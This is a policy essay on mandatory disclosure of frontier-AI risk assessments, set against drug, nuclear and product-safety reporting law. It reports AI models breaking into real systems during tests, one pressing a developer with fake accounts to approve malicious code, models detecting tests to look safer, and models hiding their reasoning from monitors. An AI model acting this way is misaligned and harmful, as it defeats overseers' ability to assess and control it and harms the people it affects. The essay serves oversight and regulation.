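These laws do not cover AI models, so the comparison below is inexact. It treats a model as a drug under trial, then the developer's whole operation as a nuclear plant, and finally the model as a consumer product.

| Case | Drug trials | Unanalyzed condition | Product defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misalignment rating moves | Yes, for the break-ins | Yes | Yes |
| The argument changes for Claude Mythos Preview | If its test results suggest a significant risk | Arguably | Probably not |
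| Anthropic's confidence about automated research falls | No | Arguably | No |
| Filters turn out to have been off for contractors | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic uses the unreleased Model 2 | If its test results suggest a significant risk | If the last assessment does not cover it and safety is significantly worse | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Only if staff kept using it | No |

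The break-ins by Claude models would trigger a report under drug, nuclear and product safety law. They happened in tests, and drug law requires a report when a test finding suggests a significant risk to people. The developer would have had to report the break-ins without waiting to decide whether the risk rating was "very low" or "low".

Drug law best fits OpenAI's shelved model because it applies before a product goes on sale and OpenAI changed its plans in response to the results. Section 15(b) covers only products that companies have distributed, so it would not cover GPT-6.1 Astra or Model 2. It would probably not cover Mythos Preview's greater abilities either, because customers pay for those abilities, as they do for a knife's sharpness, though a regulator could still decide that the risk was unreasonable.

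The missing filters resemble the missing fire barrier because Anthropic's assessment had assumed a protection that was not there. The nuclear rule would have required a report even though the gap had closed. Drug law gives weaker support for requiring a report here because Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, and a failed safeguard alone is not evidence that the model had hurt anyone.

The time limits would also have led to earlier reporting. If Anthropic's staff found the gap by 30 April, the product-safety timetable would have required a report by 15 May, 91 days before the public learned of the gap. The rule on nuclear defects would have required a first notice around 9 July, 36 days before the public learned of it. Both reports would have gone to a regulator, which might not have published them.

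### Do these rules depend on better measurements?

Engineers can measure a crack in a pipe, and doctors can measure liver enzyme levels. Many of the NRC's examples rely on agreed numbers, such as published weld standards and limits on how fast a containment building may leak. Misalignment has no comparable measures. Tests for it saturate, experts disagree about what the results mean, and a developer has no well-aligned copy of the same model to use as a control. A critic could therefore argue that "significantly degrades safety" has no settled meaning for a language model, as it does for a reactor.

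The objection is right about the numbers, but the triggers depend on them less than it implies. All three can apply to failures that nobody predicted. The garage fan is defective even though no one knows why it fails. A drug reaction can be reportable because the brochure did not mention it. During an event at a nuclear plant, the owner must immediately report information about "plant behavior that is not understood". In each case the company compares what it has observed with what people were relying on, and a developer could do the same without a scale of misalignment. For example, no such scale was needed to see that a model had entered a real company's computers during tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

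Nuclear law also requires a reactor owner to report within eight hours if an event causes a major loss of its capacity to assess an emergency, for instance because many control-room instruments have failed. A developer whose main tests have saturated is in a similar position, though it loses its ability to measure over months rather than hours. The NRC's staff proposed dropping this trigger and five others in 2024, but the eCFR still includes it in the rules that the NRC completed in March 2026 for a new class of reactor licence.

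Good instruments also do not help people who do not use them. The nuclear industry had decades of measurements, but the operator of Davis-Besse had not properly inspected its reactor's lid.

The critic's point about deception is stronger. Unlike acid, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If it hides its tendencies well enough, the developer would have nothing to report under any of these rules. This problem weakens every duty that depends on what a company has found, including those in securities law. It is a reason to require good monitoring as well as prompt reports.

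In the older regimes, the regulator also gets the baseline in advance, an advantage that no wording can copy. The FDA sees the investigator brochure before a trial starts, and the NRC reviews a plant's safety analysis before it licenses the plant. An AI developer writes its own baseline, and if it writes that its models "may behave in unexpected ways", no later behaviour will count as unexpected. The new reactor rules refer to a condition "not analyzed under § 53.450", the section that sets out which analyses the owner must do. An AI law could likewise list what a risk assessment must cover, including the safeguards it relies on, the models in use and the tests behind each rating. A developer would then have to report when any of these turned out to be wrong or missing in a way that made its models significantly less safe.

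## What a securities-style rule would miss

A securities-style rule requires a listed company to publish what it has learned. But a model can become more dangerous at a company that is not listed, has not noticed the change, or has misread its own evidence. The rule also would not stop a company from using the model after disclosing the problem.

### Developers outside the rule

Securities disclosure duties depend on whether and where a company's shares trade. In December 2026, OpenAI could revise a rating without having to make a public filing, and so could a Chinese developer with no securities trading in the United States. A stock listing would not necessarily lead to disclosure, because a rule triggered by revisions would not apply to a company that has never published an assessment. Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are both listed, but in a graded comparison of developers' safety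 practices that Axios reported, they and DeepSeek had published no safety framework.

A failed safety test may also be financially immaterial at the largest companies, so staff in the AI unit may never mention it to the lawyers who write the filings. At SpaceX, where the AI segment brought in about half of third-quarter revenue, the lawyers would be more likely to ask about such tests.

The best fix is to attach the disclosure duty to the model instead of the developer's shares. The state laws on frontier AI already define developers by computing power and revenue, and a duty to publish revised assessments could use the same definitions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet's AI unit would all have the same duty. Outside reviewers can also cover different kinds of companies together. In its pilot study of AI agents used inside developers, METR assessed two AI specialists, Anthropic and OpenAI,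 and two much larger businesses, Google and Meta, over the same four weeks in early 2026.

A country can require disclosure from any foreign developer that sells access to a model there. It can do little to enforce this against a developer that releases a model for anyone to download and has no local office or customers. The law could instead require companies that host such a model to publish the developer's assessment or state that none exists. Customers would then at least know if there was no assessment, though a host knows far less about a model than its developer does.

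### No finding, no revision

In the comparison Axios reported, Meta and xAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok, had risk-management frameworks but had not committed to safety monitoring or shown more than minimal investment in safety research. According to thezvi, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. xAI may still run tests, but under a rule triggered by revisions, a company that looks for few problems and finds none has less to disclose than Anthropic, which searched 481 million transcripts and had to explain what it found.

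Even a company that looks for incidents may miss some. Anthropic's first search for break-ins relied on AI agents, because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly. Anthropic later acknowledged that the search missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth break-in. A short deadline can make this worse, since a developer in a hurry will search less thoroughly.

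Saturated tests cause the same problem more slowly. Each new model scores near the top, so staff have no new number to explain, and the rating gradually loses its connection to the evidence. Readers may also disagree about whether the rating has changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a summary of the August report, describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low" with less conviction, but the table in the February report had put it at "very low".

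A model that recognises a test can make the results look better than they should. In a hacking exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it normally did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

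Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or a greater awareness of being tested. If training is the reason, the risk has fallen, but greater awareness would produce the same scores while making the test less useful and perhaps leaving the risk unchanged.

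The difference can be large. Suppose staff think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a new model has some dangerous tendency, and that their test would expose the tendency nine times in ten. A safe model always passes. If the new model passes, the chance that it has the tendency falls to:

(1/100 × 1/10) ÷ (1/100 × 1/10 + 99/100) ≈ 1/1,000

Now suppose a model with this tendency would recognise the test four times in five, and would then behave well. The test would expose it only 18% of the time, so after a pass the chance is:

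(1/100 × 82/100) ÷ (1/100 × 82/100 + 99/100) ≈ 1/120

The developer records a pass in both cases, but the second model is about eight times as likely to be dangerous. The calculation depends on how often a dangerous model would recognise the test, which staff cannot learn by watching safe ones. Similarly, thezvi thinks test awareness undermines Anthropic's assessment much more if the model is dangerous, in response to Anthropic's argument that awareness only partly undermines it.

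METR (2026) raised this concern before the August report, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment tests were. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Monitoring may also be becoming less useful. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that newer models show less of this reasoning, and that the most advanced internal ones have sometimes hidden or misrepresented it.

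A legislature could partly address this by making ratings expire. A rating might lapse after six months, for example, unless the developer renewed it with tests that the model could have failed. A developer without such tests would have to call the model unassessed, and its customers would probably notice.

The developer could also measure how well its tests work by building models with known flaws and counting how many the tests expose. Anthropic's August report draws on experience of this kind, but thezvi finds that part of the argument hard for an outsider to evaluate. A published count would help. If the tests exposed 18 of 20 flawed models one year and 9 of 20 the next, the developer would have a change to report even if no model in use had failed a test. The method is limited because flaws that engineers insert on purpose may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

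### When the assessment is wrong

On 20 October 2026, 67 days after Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low", METR published its assessment of the argument for that rating (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but for a different reason from Anthropic's. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training.

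They also thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. METR had read the internal version. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight." They relied only on Anthropic's internal report because METR had agreed to do the work before Anthropic offered evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication checks.

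Two people can agree on a rating and still disagree about what will happen next. Take the earlier formula, which multiplies the chance that a model attempts sabotage, the chance that it has the skill, and the chance that the safeguards fail. With invented figures, a developer that trusts its training and safeguards might estimate:

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

A reviewer who trusts neither, but thinks the model lacks the skill, might estimate:

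1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/20,000

The developer and the reviewer would both call the risk low. Then the developer trains a model that certainly has the skill, so the middle figure, the probability of having it, becomes 1 in both calculations. The developer's estimate rises to 1 in 2,000 and the reviewer's to 1 in 20. The reviewer accepts the current model's rating but would seriously dispute the developer's rating of the new one.

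METR's review leaves Anthropic in roughly that position. METR's agreement depended on the limits of the July models, and within five weeks Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A rule triggered by a developer's change of mind would not require disclosure here, because Anthropic had not changed its mind. It had published its rating, explained it at length and, as far as anyone knows, believed it.

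An assessment can also be wrong because it covers the wrong dangers. The August report lists eight paths by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company. thezvi calls these paths plausible but objects that Anthropic wrote the list and then explained why each item was unlikely, which reveals little about dangers the company did not think of. He also thinks the report focuses too much on deliberate harm. In his reading, most of the damage in OpenAI's incidents earlier in 2026 was a side effect of models pursuing other goals.

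Outside review is the obvious fix, and some evidence suggests it works. In its May review of the risk from automated research, METR recommended a larger staff survey with finer-grained answer options. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not consider that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced researchers. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report in response, which would change the argument behind the rating but not the rating itself.

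Such reviews happen only when somebody asks for them. The trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors could have requested an outside review of the August report, but thezvi noted at the time that it had not. A law could require the review and start a disclosure deadline when the reviewer rejects either the rating or the methods. The reviewer should have to judge the two separately, because if reviewers could only agree or disagree with the "low" rating, METR's October verdict would have counted as agreement.

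A rule could also require the developer to state in advance what would make its argument fail. If a rating depends on models being unable to carry out a long plan unnoticed, the developer would state that in its report and name the test result that would show otherwise. That result would trigger disclosure regardless of what executives then thought of the risk.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a developer must disclose any estimate that has at least doubled. It publishes an estimate of 1 in 10,000 and reviews it every three months. Each time, it raises the estimate by 40% in good faith, because each new model is a bit more capable and each monitor a bit less reliable. The table compares two ways of measuring the change. All figures are invented.

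| Review | Estimate per 10,000 | Compared with the previous review | Compared with the last disclosed estimate | Disclosure under the second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | – | – | Published |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | No |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 times | 1.96 times | No |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | Yes |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | No |
| 5 | 5.4 | 1.4 times | 1.96 times | No |
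| 6 | 7.5 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | Yes |

After 18 months the estimated risk is seven and a half times as high. The developer never has to disclose anything if it compares each estimate with the previous one, but it has to disclose twice if it uses a cumulative baseline, which is the last estimate it disclosed.

The baseline has to be a number or range that the developer published. If repeating the words "very low" in a scheduled report counted as a new disclosure, the developer could reset the baseline twice a year without telling anyone that its estimate of the risk had risen. The baseline also has to carry over from one model to the next, because a developer that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor will find a small difference every time, even if those differences add up to a large one.

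Even with a cumulative baseline, a developer can stay just below the threshold, as in the second and fifth reviews. Something similar happened with automated research at Anthropic. In August, the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was still below its early-warning level of roughly two, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that it was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

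The public statement was accurate if the central estimate was right. But readers could not tell whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A rule could therefore require disclosure whenever a developer thinks it may plausibly have crossed a threshold. This would cause some false alarms, but that seems acceptable because the disclosure is meant to give early warning.

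A developer can change the threshold as well as the estimate. thezvi no longer takes safety frameworks literally, because he expects that if a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, its developer will redraw the line or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line. To make changes to the threshold visible, a developer would have to keep reporting against the old one for about a year after adopting a new one.

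### Whose judgement counts as the company's

On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another debate was over whether to keep the best models for internal use only.

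OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed training a recent model so it could improve security.

It is hard to judge how much weight the news report deserves, because its sources are anonymous, two dozen people are a small part of two large companies, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Their doubts also do not directly contradict the published rating. The August report covers only the models Anthropic had by July, and an employee could accept "low" for those and still think the next one too dangerous to release. But the same concern had appeared elsewhere for months. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source on 10 August on "a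 lot of real concern internally" among researchers. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead publicly quoted an essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

If half the safety staff at a listed developer believed a model was out of control and the executives did not, it is unclear whether the company's assessment would have changed. A legislature could count only the view of the executives who sign the assessment, which is easy to prove, but executives also have to think about competitors. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

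The evidence on who is more worried is mixed. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, but Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both may be right, since senior researchers are not necessarily executives. If so, the signature would come from executives rather than from the senior researchers who are more worried.

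At the other extreme, a legislature could treat the company as knowing whatever any employee believes, much as product safety law treats what employees know about defects. That works for a fact, such as a fire in an air conditioner. But someone at every large developer will always think the rating is too low, so applying the rule to opinions about catastrophe would put all of these companies permanently in breach.

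A better approach is to publish the spread of opinion. Suppose ten people assess a model. Eight put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and two put it at 1 in 100. The middle estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the average is:

(8 × 1/10,000 + 2 × 1/100) ÷ 10 ≈ 1/480

A reader who saw only the middle estimate would not know that two of the ten assessors thought the risk was 100 times as high. If the number of dissenters rose from two to five, the developer would have to report that, even if its executives had not changed their view. Assessors would have to give their estimates separately, before any discussion, and the law would need to protect them from retaliation. It should also define who counts as an assessor, so that the developer could not quietly drop the pessimists.

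Anthropic has done some of this voluntarily. In October 2025 it published the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues alongside an internal review by two other employees and an independent review by METR. Requiring such reviewers to state their own estimates would be a modest step.

### Publicity without the power to stop anything

When investors read bad news about a model, they can sell their shares, but the model keeps running. Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, when it announced its release pause. A worse rating also does not oblige the company to stop. Critics say the current version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

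Publicity can still change what companies do. News that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to go back through its own test records, although no regulator had ordered it to. Anthropic found three break-ins that it had missed, and these contributed to a worse rating.

Public scrutiny also makes it harder for developers to maintain reassuring claims. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei accepted the company could have handled it better.

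Other cases are less clear. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model and adopted new safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had just said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The contrast probably embarrassed Anthropic a little. But OpenAI had acted on its own test results before the public knew of them, so publicity did not cause its decision.

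The public reaction to the November report on staff doubts shows the limits of publicity alone, since members of Congress could not stop a model by making statements. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026).

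Courts can order companies to stop an activity. On 12 November, a coalition of nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking the court to block them from developing AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups accuse the companies of knowingly creating catastrophic risks and cite years of warnings by the companies' own executives. Honest disclosure thus gives opponents material for a lawsuit, which makes disclosure a stronger check but also gives executives a reason to warn less.

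Under the older safety regimes, reports go to an agency that can act on them. The FDA can put a drug trial on hold, and the NRC can order a reactor to shut down. The SEC can punish a company for a misleading statement about a model but has no power over the model itself. Some bills pending in Congress would let a regulator block dangerous AI models.

A regulator's power to order a halt could distort the assessments it depends on. If a rating of "moderate" meant an automatic halt, few developers would give that rating, and staff would argue about the word with billions of dollars at stake. The regulator should therefore act on facts and an outside reviewer's opinion, not on the developer's own rating. A developer that promptly reported a worse rating would face questions but no automatic penalty.

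Companies also have a fair complaint about arbitrary decisions. In June, investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case rulings on who could use a model (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). A startup founder warned in the same article that developers might game any benchmark the rules relied on. Published criteria, a short initial hold and a right of appeal would answer much of the complaint about arbitrary decisions. Outside testers who keep some of their tests secret would help prevent gaming.

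Finally, a regulator would need the power to restrict a model's internal use as well as its release. Some of the people Mills spoke to think companies should keep their strongest models internal, where a release ban would not apply, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The regulator could, for instance, bar a model from work on its successor until an outside reviewer had examined the monitoring.
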